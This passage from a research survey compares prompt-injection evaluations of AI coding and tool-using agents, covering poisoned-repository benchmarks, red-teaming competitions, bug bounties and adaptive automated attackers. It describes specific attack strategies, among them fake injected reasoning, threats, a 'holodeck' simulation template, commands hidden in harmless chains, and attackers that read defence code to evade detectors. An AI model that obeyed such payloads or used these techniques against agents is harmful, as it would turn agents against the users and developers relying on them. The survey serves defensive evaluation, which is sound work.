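The wording of the request had a much smaller effect. Very short, vague requests lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, and requests full of typos left it almost unchanged at 26.5%. Zhu and colleagues explain the drop in two incompatible ways, suggesting in one passage that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned file, and in another that the agent does less. Their worked example supports the second explanation. The agent made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands after the short request, compared with 52 and six after the neutral one. Short requests also led to fewer completed tasks, so they are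 a poor defence.

Security rules helped the agent notice attacks more than stop them. Adding the rules to ordinary skills raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%, while the attack success rate fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, which could be due to chance. The warning often came after the code had run.

### Small models that run locally

*RepoGuardBench* tests agents built on open-weight models. It contains 80 synthetic single-file repair tasks and 14 hand-picked multi-file Python tasks. The payloads appear in five kinds of repository text and have five goals, each a harmless imitation of a real attack. The main experiment covers four sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder programming model and eight lightweight defences.

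Larger models in this family proposed the unsafe action more often. The rate rose from 0% at 1.5 billion parameters to 22% at 3 billion, 58% at 7 billion and 83% at 14 billion. Unsafe actions that took effect also increased with model size. Code comments and rule files were the most dangerous places for a payload.

Under a strict sandbox, only 2.1% of attacks were complete successes. In most of these, a rule file led the agent to delete tests. The sandbox allowed or blocked actions based on file paths, which don't show whether deleting a test is sabotage or a reasonable part of the repair. None of the five main defences was clearly better than the others at preserving the agent's ability to complete its tasks.

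### Newer and larger models

Some evidence suggests that the high rates come from older models and the low ones from newer models. Inspect Evals reports that resistance on CodeIPI, the benchmark with 35 injected samples, rose from 68.6% to 88.6% between generations of Claude and from 85.7% to 97.1% between generations of OpenAI models. But with so few samples, the improvement for OpenAI amounts to four more attacks resisted.

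Zhu and colleagues found no such improvement between two closely related OpenAI models. They ran the cases without skills or rules on other agents and models:

| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | Agent warned | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 10.5% | 36.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 12.8% | 29.1% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

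In Codex, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 changed the attack's success rate by less than half a percentage point, so a newer model is not necessarily safer in a poisoned repository. Because the payload is code, the result is weak evidence on whether GPT-5.5 is better at ignoring written instructions.

Model size alone is a poor guide to resistance. Unexpectedly, the smallest of the Qwen models was the only one that never proposed an unsafe action, perhaps because it was too weak to carry out the attack. In Nakibly and Babo's replay of real payloads, by contrast, only the smallest of the five models complied with any. The other four were more capable and presumably had more training against injection.

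Within a single harness, the choice of model affects how well an agent resists prompt injection. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) tested malicious skills in Claude Code with three models. The defences let through 144 payloads with Sonnet, 180 with GLM and 219 with MiniMax. In the most severe categories, such as giving an attacker remote control, the agent executed 13.7% of payloads with MiniMax and none with Sonnet or GLM. Only 1.6% of all payloads got past all three models, so an attack that works on one model often fails on another.

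### Harness and permissions

With GPT-5.4 in both agents, planted code succeeded about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. When the user asked the agent to run the tests, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of Codex's runs and 13.1% of OpenCode's. The difference must come from something other than the model. OpenCode completed fewer tasks, so it may have run less of the project. It also gave fewer warnings than Codex, and warned the user in 2.5% of the runs where the user asked for the tests, so its lower attack rate isn't evidence that it recognises attacks better.

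Claude Code's low rate of 6.6% is even harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues call it consistently the most resistant configuration, yet their inventory records no completed tasks in 610 runs, which suggests a problem with the runs or the task scorer. The paper also gives two different completion rates for Codex with GPT-5.4 without skills or rules, 36.8% in the inventory and 64.3% in another table. Until the researchers explain these figures, the 6.6% is weak evidence that Claude Code resists attacks while doing useful work.

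Permissions affect the rate more directly. Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues let their agents act without human approval, so there was no point at which a careful user might have stopped the attack. This makes large experiments practical and matches how some programmers work. Teams that require approval for each command face a different risk, which also depends on how closely people read requests before approving them.

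*GitInject* (2026) uses real GitHub infrastructure to reproduce attacks on agents that run in automated GitHub jobs. Agents from all four AI providers in the study were vulnerable to at least one attack in their default configuration. The most serious vulnerabilities depended on how a standard step for copying the repository stores credentials. A simulated environment without this step would miss them, even with good payloads.

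### Payloads that look like part of the job

Whether a prompt injection succeeds can depend heavily on how the attacker presents the instruction. Liu and colleagues showed this in Cursor by varying the framing of 20 of their payloads while keeping the requested actions the same. When they removed most of the framing that made the action look like a required step, none of the 20 worked in one version and one worked in another. When they kept the framing but moved or slightly rephrased it, 17 and 19 worked. A benchmark with poorly written payloads can therefore report an attack success rate near zero for an agent that better-written payloads could easily compromise.

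This may also explain part of the gap between Codex's 79.2% in *IssueTrojanBench* and its 22.6% in CIPR. Singh and colleagues put the attack in or around the issue the user asked the agent to resolve, so the agent had a good reason to follow the injected instructions. In CIPR, the user's request was about the project in general or a genuine issue, and the agent might never run the planted code. The studies also differ in their repositories, goals and versions of Codex, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much of the gap this explains.

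Agents also have more trouble rejecting harmful actions that resemble routine work. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents often failed to distinguish malicious commands from legitimate setup, such as inspecting the environment or setting variables. Qwen Code more easily recognized commands that send data over the network as out of place. These attacks succeeded against it 38.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the Gemini agent. The two agents differ in both model and harness, so the comparison can't show which caused the gap.

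*Trojan Horse* (2026) introduces a benchmark that records how the attack is disguised in every case. Each case is a poisoned copy of a real project, labeled with the type of file that carries the payload and the method of concealment. Researchers can use these labels to compare how often different disguises succeed against the same agent.

### What the scorer counts

Some of the spread in attack success rates comes from scoring. In the study of malicious skills, 144 payloads got past Claude Code with Sonnet, but the agent executed only 25. The attack success rate is about 13% if it counts every payload that got past the agent and about 2% if it counts only those the agent executed.

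The four main benchmarks also count an attack as successful at different stages. *RepoGuardBench* counts unsafe actions that the agent proposes, including those that a sandbox would block. Liu and colleagues count a command that the agent runs, even if it fails halfway. Zhu and colleagues require data to reach the attacker's server, so they would count an attack as failed if the agent ran the planted code but the connection failed. Ranking agents from different benchmarks by their published rates would therefore partly reflect these differences in scoring.

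*GitInject* uses another standard. Its finding about the four providers requires only one successful attack on each, which is enough to show that a vulnerability exists and needs fixing. The finding does not measure how often an attack on a particular team would succeed, and *GitInject* is explicitly not an exhaustive benchmark.

### What the user asks for

Liu and colleagues concluded that an attack's success does not depend on what the developer types, which seems to contradict CIPR. They tested 20 payloads with each of five requests, and 15 to 19 worked each time. Even a request to rewrite the README led the agent to find and follow the poisoned rule file.

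The two results are compatible because the payloads reach the agent in different ways. Agents look for rule files whatever the task is, so changing the request did little to reduce exposure. The planted code in CIPR takes effect only if the agent runs a particular file, which depends largely on the request. A team can therefore reduce its risk from a poisoned test file by limiting which tasks it delegates, but this would probably do little against a poisoned rule file.

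The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. CIPR weights its four tasks equally, which gives an overall rate of about 23% for Codex with GPT-5.4. Suppose one team uses the agent to run tests three quarters of the time and to fix bugs the rest of the time, and another team does the reverse. At CIPR's rates for those two tasks, the first team's average would be about 36% and the second team's about 18%, with the same agent, model and planted code.

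## Competitions in which people attack the models

The coding benchmarks described so far mostly replay payloads that researchers prepared in advance. A real attacker can watch how the agent responds, change the payload and try again. Red-teaming competitions pay people to do this. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers constantly look for new techniques and tailor them to their targets. Organisers can save the attacks that worked and replay them against later models. Saved attacks don't adapt to the new model, so a low attack success rate on a replay is weaker evidence of resistance than a low rate against people.

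### The 2025 competition and the ART benchmark

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions on a website called the Gray Swan Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a harmful goal and a definition of success. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, whose names the site hid. An automated judge gave a quick verdict on each submission, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute could review appeals. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model.

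Participants got every model to carry out every type of harmful behaviour. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4% of the total. The paper reports an overall attack success rate of 12.7%, but it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. By that measure, the success rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

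To build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, the organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter language-model judge. They then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which left 4,700. In a test on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, a single attack produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the rate approached 100% for most models.

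Anthropic used a narrower version in its system cards. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, and the recent cards covered only indirect injection, in 19 scenarios. They reported the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within one, ten or 100 attempts. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the rates within 100 attempts were:

| Model | With extended thinking | Without |
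|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.6% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Figures for older models may not be comparable with these, because earlier cards also reported direct attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, for example, gives an attack success rate of 63% within 100 attempts for Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Part of the apparent improvement since then could come from Anthropic changing which attacks it reports.

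In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic explained why ART had become less informative. Red-teamers had developed the attacks against earlier models, the scenarios had become simple for current ones, and ART covered only tool use, so it had no coding scenarios. The measurements were also noisy at such low rates. If all 19 scenarios count equally, each accounts for 5.3 percentage points, more than the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with thinking. Anthropic announced a replacement in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card and dropped ART from the next card.

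Anthropic says its models have largely saturated ART. A saturated benchmark can no longer rank models, but those models may still be vulnerable. An attacker with 100 tries and a library of old payloads still had nearly a one in ten chance of succeeding against Opus 4.8.

### A competition that required concealment

Dziemian and colleagues ran a second competition, which covered only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-using agents, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a graphical interface. The main results exclude the four scenarios from a pilot round. The organisers switched off filters and other safeguards, and they disabled thinking on all but three models.

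A participant chose a scenario and an anonymous model, read the conversation up to that point, and wrote text for one marked gap in an email, file or web page. They knew the exact action they had to get the agent to take. After seeing the agent's response, they could revise the text or submit it for judging.

A program then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether it concealed the attack. An attack generally had to score at least 7 on each criterion to pass. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program, which did not check for concealment, although Gray Swan's summary presents concealment as a condition for every counted attack.

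After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts (the 272,000 in most accounts), of which participants submitted 67,634 for judging and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The published rates use attempts:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
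| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

The concealment rule affected the models unequally. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the language model judge's check. Only 23.7% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Without the concealment rule, Gemini's rate would have been about eight times that of Opus, compared with 17 times in the published results. Some of Opus 4.5's lead came from attempts in which the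 agent took the harmful action but its response revealed the attack or otherwise failed the judge's criteria.

Across all the models, general capability correlated only weakly with attack success rate, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against one as against the other.

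A more skilled or persistent attacker could exceed the success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report, since the participants had limited time and modest prizes. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because a real attacker would rarely see the whole conversation or know which action to demand. That claim is too strong, because having more information than most attackers doesn't make up for limits on skill and persistence. The organisers also didn't test attacks that escalate over several turns.

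### The results for coding

The attack success rate was lowest for coding agents:

| Surface | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

The organisers built the coding scenarios from copies of open-source repositories, pull request reviews and records of real coding sessions. They left the gap for the payload where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. The harmful action was always related to the agent's work. For example, an attacker might have to get an agent that was fixing a bug to insert a backdoor.

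In some examples from the published judging criteria, the payload is in a comment in a Makefile, a file of build commands. Under one criterion, the attack failed if the agent asked for confirmation or expressed doubt about running a command it found there. Under another, the attack succeeded only if the agent justified a destructive command as ordinary maintenance. The 2.51% figure therefore understates how often agents took the harmful action.

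Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on coding agents had a low success rate because the scenarios came from real sessions and may therefore have resembled the models' safety training. If so, coding agents have learned to resist attacks in familiar settings, and the result might not carry over to an unusual harness. But the competition can't show that this resemblance explains the low rate, because participants chose where to spend their effort and the harmful goals differed between surfaces.

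The narrow confidence interval is misleading, as it would be for *IssueTrojanBench*, because the attempts aren't independent. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and there were only 15 coding scenarios. The 2.51% figure also combines results from models as different as Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't describe any agent a team could run.

The organisers used language models to sort the attacks into 27 strategies. Inserting fake reasoning that made the agent appear to have already decided to take the harmful action had the highest overall success rate, at 4.3%. Threats and promises of reward succeeded 4.0% of the time. Redefining words succeeded 1.9% of the time; one such payload described a setting that skips permission checks as making the agent ask for permission more often. Hiding a harmful shell command in a chain of harmless ones was the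 only strategy to rank in the top three on more than one surface. Each attempt used four strategies on average, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one strategy.

### How attacks transfer between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They replayed these against all 13 models and two others. How well attacks transferred to other models depended strongly on which model they were developed against.

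The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. An attack that breaks a resistant model apparently exploits a weakness that most models share. The 2025 competition showed the same pattern, and attacks there also transferred well between models from the same developer.

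One attack template worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacker told the agent that its surroundings were a simulation, a "holodeck", and supplied a fake control panel with instructions. All 63 attacks of this type came from one participant. Without that person, the competition would probably have found fewer weaknesses in several models, so its results depend on who takes part.

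The replays produced much higher rates than the competition:

| Model | In the competition or new | Success rate of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | In the competition | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | In the competition | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | New | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | In the competition | 2.5% |

The replayed attacks had higher success rates because each had already worked at least once, whereas the competition rates include all the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45% on the replayed attacks is therefore not directly comparable with its 8.5% in the competition.

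Selection also affected the mix of attacks. The set has 344 attacks found against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 found against Opus 4.5, because participants had found far fewer ways to break Opus. A resistant model is therefore tested mostly with attacks that had beaten weaker models. Judging by the reported rates, the attacks found against Opus 4.5 accounted for at least a third of the successful replays against it, though they made up less than 2% of the set. A new model that was as resistant as Opus 4.5 but had different weaknesses would look safer than Opus 4.5 on this set, because nobody had searched for those weaknesses.

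Many attacks that succeeded in the competition failed when the researchers replayed them on the same model. They had run each attack only once per model at first, so some of the original successes were partly luck.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark

Anthropic replaced ART with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Anthropic's system cards cite the paper by Dziemian and colleagues as the source, but the attacks come from a later round in early 2026, with 28 new scenarios. Gray Swan, the UK and US government institutes, Anthropic and other developers built the benchmark together. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use, and the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The benchmark's developers removed duplicates, then selected 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models.

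Anthropic published these results in July 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 5. All the models used extended thinking.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 30.4% |
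| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 43.9% |

An attacker with one try against Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was more likely to succeed than an attacker with 15 tries against Opus 5. GPT-5.6 also improved little on GPT-5.5, and the other two GPT-5.6 models did considerably worse.

The differences among the Claude models are less certain. Each of the 28 equally weighted scenarios is worth about 3.6 percentage points, so within 15 attempts, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by one scenario and Mythos 5 by a sixth of one. On a single attempt, Opus 5's 0.2% equals about two of the 1,130 attacks, and Opus 4.8's 0.5% equals about six. But the gap between Opus 5 and Sol is five scenarios, which is unlikely to be noise.

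Neither card breaks down the IPI rates by surface in its discussion of the results. A model could have a low overall rate and still be weak in the coding scenarios, as happened with Sonnet 4.6 in a live competition described below.

### Why the comparison is uneven

In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic warns that the results for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable with the others, because both models were targets in the competition that supplied the attacks. Participants had seen how these two models responded and adjusted their payloads until they worked. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 faced only attacks that people had developed on other models. This difference accounts for part of Sonnet 5's improvement over Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark, but the benchmark can't show how much.

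Leaving out the models that took part doesn't completely remove the problem, because related models may share their weaknesses. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 might work unusually well on later Claude models, which would make those models look worse than they are. Training could have the opposite effect. After the first IPI competition, the organisers gave each partner laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, to help it make its models more resistant. If they did the same after the later round, a developer could have trained its next model on some of the benchmark's attacks. It isn't possible to tell from the rates alone which effect is larger.

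Attacks that transfer well are strong and allow a fair test of weaknesses that many models share, but selecting for them excludes payloads that break only one model. A real attacker who knows which agent a project uses could use such a payload. The 2.0% for Opus 5 therefore measures how well it resists attacks that have succeeded on other models. It may be much more vulnerable to someone who spends a week working only on attacks against it.

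Anthropic also tested Claude without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public endpoints, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would have lowered the other models' rates, so they can't explain Claude's lead. But the table may compare Claude alone with GPT-5.6 plus a filter. It also doesn't cover products such as Claude Code and Codex, which add their own protections.

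### Live bug bounties

In a live bug bounty, people attack the current models, so the test doesn't rely on old attacks. Anthropic and Gray Swan have held two, each lasting a week, with prizes for successful injections. The organisers hid the models' names. They also allowed each participant at most one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could raise a model's attack success rate by resubmitting a payload that had already worked.

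The first, reported in the Opus 4.8 card, had four scenarios each for tool use, coding and browser use. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 but more resistant than Sonnet 4.6 and comparable models from other developers. The ART results had ranked the three Claude models in the same order.

For the second, in the Sonnet 5 card, the organisers wrote 11 new scenarios and replaced browser use with computer use. Anthropic gives these rates for three Claude models:

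| Model | All scenarios | Coding | Tool use | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 0.41% | 0% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 3.3% | 0.83% | 0.45% |

Across all scenarios, the rate was 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the weakest model in the bounty reached 14.29%. Mythos 5 did not take part because Anthropic had withdrawn it in response to a US export control directive.

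Coding was by far the weakest surface for Sonnet 4.6, with an attack success rate four times as high as for tool use. In the earlier competition, coding had been the safest surface on average, so a low pooled rate for coding does not guarantee that a particular model is safe there. A low overall rate does not guarantee it either, since Sonnet 4.6's overall rate of 1.41% greatly understates how often these attackers could turn it against a programmer.

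The drop from 3.3% to 0.1% between the two Sonnet models is good evidence of improvement, because participants could adapt to both during the same week. The difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is harder to judge. If each had received 2,000 coding attempts, Sonnet 5's rate would mean two successful attacks and Opus 4.8's would mean eight, all in the same four scenarios, so one talented participant could have changed the order. The two models tied overall because Opus 4.8 did better at tool use.

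As with the IPI benchmark, other developers' models ran in their production configuration, while Claude ran without the probes and harness defences that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic therefore calls the results a lower bound on the robustness of its deployed systems. That is reasonable for the same participants and scenarios, but a deployed agent could do worse against an attacker who has more than a week or more to gain than the prize.

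Outside these programmes, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret (Willison, 2026). None of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. That would put the success rate of future attacks very probably below 0.05% if the emails were a random sample of them, but they weren't. The assistant's prompt also prohibited revealing credentials or running commands on the basis of an email, and a coding agent couldn't follow such a strict rule and still do its job. Willison takes the result as a sign that training against injection is working, but still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

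Opus 5 had no bounty result when it came out. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was still setting up the bounty and would update the system card once results were available. Anthropic based its claim that Opus 5 was the most resistant Opus model for coding on the replayed IPI attacks and on Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier models.

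## Automated attackers that learn from failed attempts

An automated attacker is a program that tries a payload on an agent, records what the agent does and uses the result to choose the next payload. Participants in Gray Swan's competitions worked in much the same way, but a developer can run an automated attacker before every release and under the same conditions for each model. Google DeepMind (2025) built one for its Gemini models partly because finding weaknesses by hand was slow and inefficient.

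A low attack success rate from such a program can mean the model resists well or the program is bad at attacking. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, when the program it had been using to test Claude on coding tasks stopped finding successful attacks on the latest Claude models.

### The loop

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a loop that most adaptive attacks share. The attacker starts with a scenario, a harmful goal and a budget of attempts, then repeats four steps:

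1. Propose one or more payloads.
2. Score each payload by placing it in the environment, running the agent and rating the outcome.
3. Select the payloads worth keeping.
4. Update whatever produces the next payloads, such as the pool of saved ones or the weights of the attacking model.

The loop ends when a payload achieves the goal or the budget runs out.

Suppose someone wants Mara's agent, from the earlier example, to add his name to her project's list of contributors. He copies her public repository, runs the same agent on his own machine and tries eight payloads, all of which fail. In seven runs the agent does nothing unusual, but in the eighth it opens the contributor list without changing it. If the scorer records only success or failure, all eight payloads get the same score and he learns nothing about what to try next. If it scores each attempt from 1 to 10, the eighth payload might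 get a 4, and the next batch would be variations on it.

Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass-or-fail score would have reduced their search to little more than guessing. They also kept the target's output as written feedback for the next round.

An attacker can raise a graded score without getting closer to its goal, which is called reward hacking. One of the defences in the study, StruQ, trains a model to ignore instructions in data, and the attacker's goal was to make the model print a particular phrase. The attacking program learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand. Scoring mistakes matter more in adaptive tests than in static ones, because an adaptive attacker searches for payloads that score well, including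 those that score well by mistake.

### The feedback each method needs

Attackers can produce the next payload in several ways, and some require much more access to the target than others:

| Method | How it produces the next payload | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Makes random changes and keeps those that raise the score | A graded score |
| Rewriting by a language model | Shows past attempts to a model, which writes new versions | The agent's visible output, ideally with a graded score |
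| Gradient-based search | Calculates which tokens to replace | The target model's weights or similar access to its internals |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains the attacking model to write payloads that score well | A numerical reward for each run |

Gradient-based search requires the most access. A gradient measures how small changes to the input would affect the probability of the output the attacker wants, and calculating it requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT. The method also has to convert its result back into real tokens, which makes it unreliable. One well-known version, GCG, uses 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence.

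The main search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier payloads. In each round, the model received a selection of them with their scores and feedback, then wrote eight new ones. The program kept good payloads of different lengths and types so that the search wouldn't narrow to a single idea too early. It could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. In the study, the attacker made five tries per session and received the target's response and a score after each. It ran 32 sessions per example, and training made it more likely to repeat choices that had led to high scores. The target's visible output can be enough to calculate a score, but the study also used the probabilities that the target assigned to the desired text, which an outsider may not be able to see.

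The attacker can improve suddenly. Its early payloads against the defence Data Sentinel all scored poorly. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that defeated the defence. A tester who had stopped before that point would have reported a success rate of zero.

An attacking model trained with reinforcement learning keeps what it has learned in its weights, so a developer can train it against one set of models and use it against another. Anthropic later did this with Shade.

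### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences of four kinds:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, and RPO adds wording optimised to prevent harmful answers.
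- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, so the researchers tested them with requests for harmful content and used prompt injection against the other ten defenses.

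The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office work, but the search attack raised this to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the trained attacker bypassed it every time. *MELON* (2025) reported average success rates of 0.24% to 1.27% across four kinds of attack, but the adaptive attacks reached 71% to 95%, depending on the model.

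On AgentDojo, the researchers ran both a static attack template and their adaptive search on several models. The results for two of them were:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
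| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Anyone testing one of these defences this way would have reported perfect protection, although the defence contributed nothing. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios.

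The adaptive figures are the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded, so they will be much higher than the attempt-level rates from the coding benchmarks, even for an equally resistant agent. Many successes came early, however. Among the scenarios that the search broke, the median number of attempts was 13 for Gemini without a defence and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. Adding MELON to GPT-5 Mini raised its median to 110.

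The study's headline claim that attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against most defences depends on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate stayed below 90% against every defence. Nasr and colleagues also write that defences based on prompting offer no improvement over an undefended model, but Spotlighting cut the rate for GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 of the 80 scenarios, which is unlikely to be chance. The team expects that a larger attack budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too. Even then, a defence that makes attacks harder has some value.

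PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI had the same effect. PromptGuard barely affected the agent's work but did little to stop the attacks.

The study left out systems that fix their sequence of actions before reading any untrusted content, because an injection could rarely change anything in the chosen scenarios, so its results aren't evidence against those systems. Such systems would suit coding agents poorly, because an agent often has to read an error message while debugging to decide what to do next. The study is strong evidence that static tests can badly overstate a defence's strength, but it can't provide a success rate for a current coding agent because it had no coding scenarios and tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

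People still did better than the search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. The best participant among those who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

### Attackers that read the defence's code

Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about it, and 95% of the time when it had MELON's paper and implementation.

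Reading a paper and its code used to take an expert's time, and a coding assistant can now do much of this work. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a study from a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, researchers gave the code of three defences to assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants found hidden prompts and assumptions in the code, then wrote payloads to fit them. *MetaPI* (2026) describes what each of the three defences checks:

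| Defence | What it checks |
|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Whether incoming text stops a separate model from giving a known answer |
| MELON | Whether the agent makes the same tool calls when the user's task is removed |
| DRIFT | Whether tool calls and their arguments match a plan and a checklist |

These checks test for signs that usually accompany an injection, but they don't directly measure whether the agent is still serving its user. An attacker who has read the code knows which signs to avoid.

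According to the study's abstract, the assistants raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%, but the abstract doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. A relative increase would be tiny if the original rate was near zero. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that coding assistants can find and exploit the assumptions behind a published defence. Anyone can read the safeguards in open-source harnesses such as OpenCode, so a test in which the attacker knows nothing about them may underestimate the risk.

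### Attackers built by OpenAI and Google

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Before settling on a payload, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary. OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

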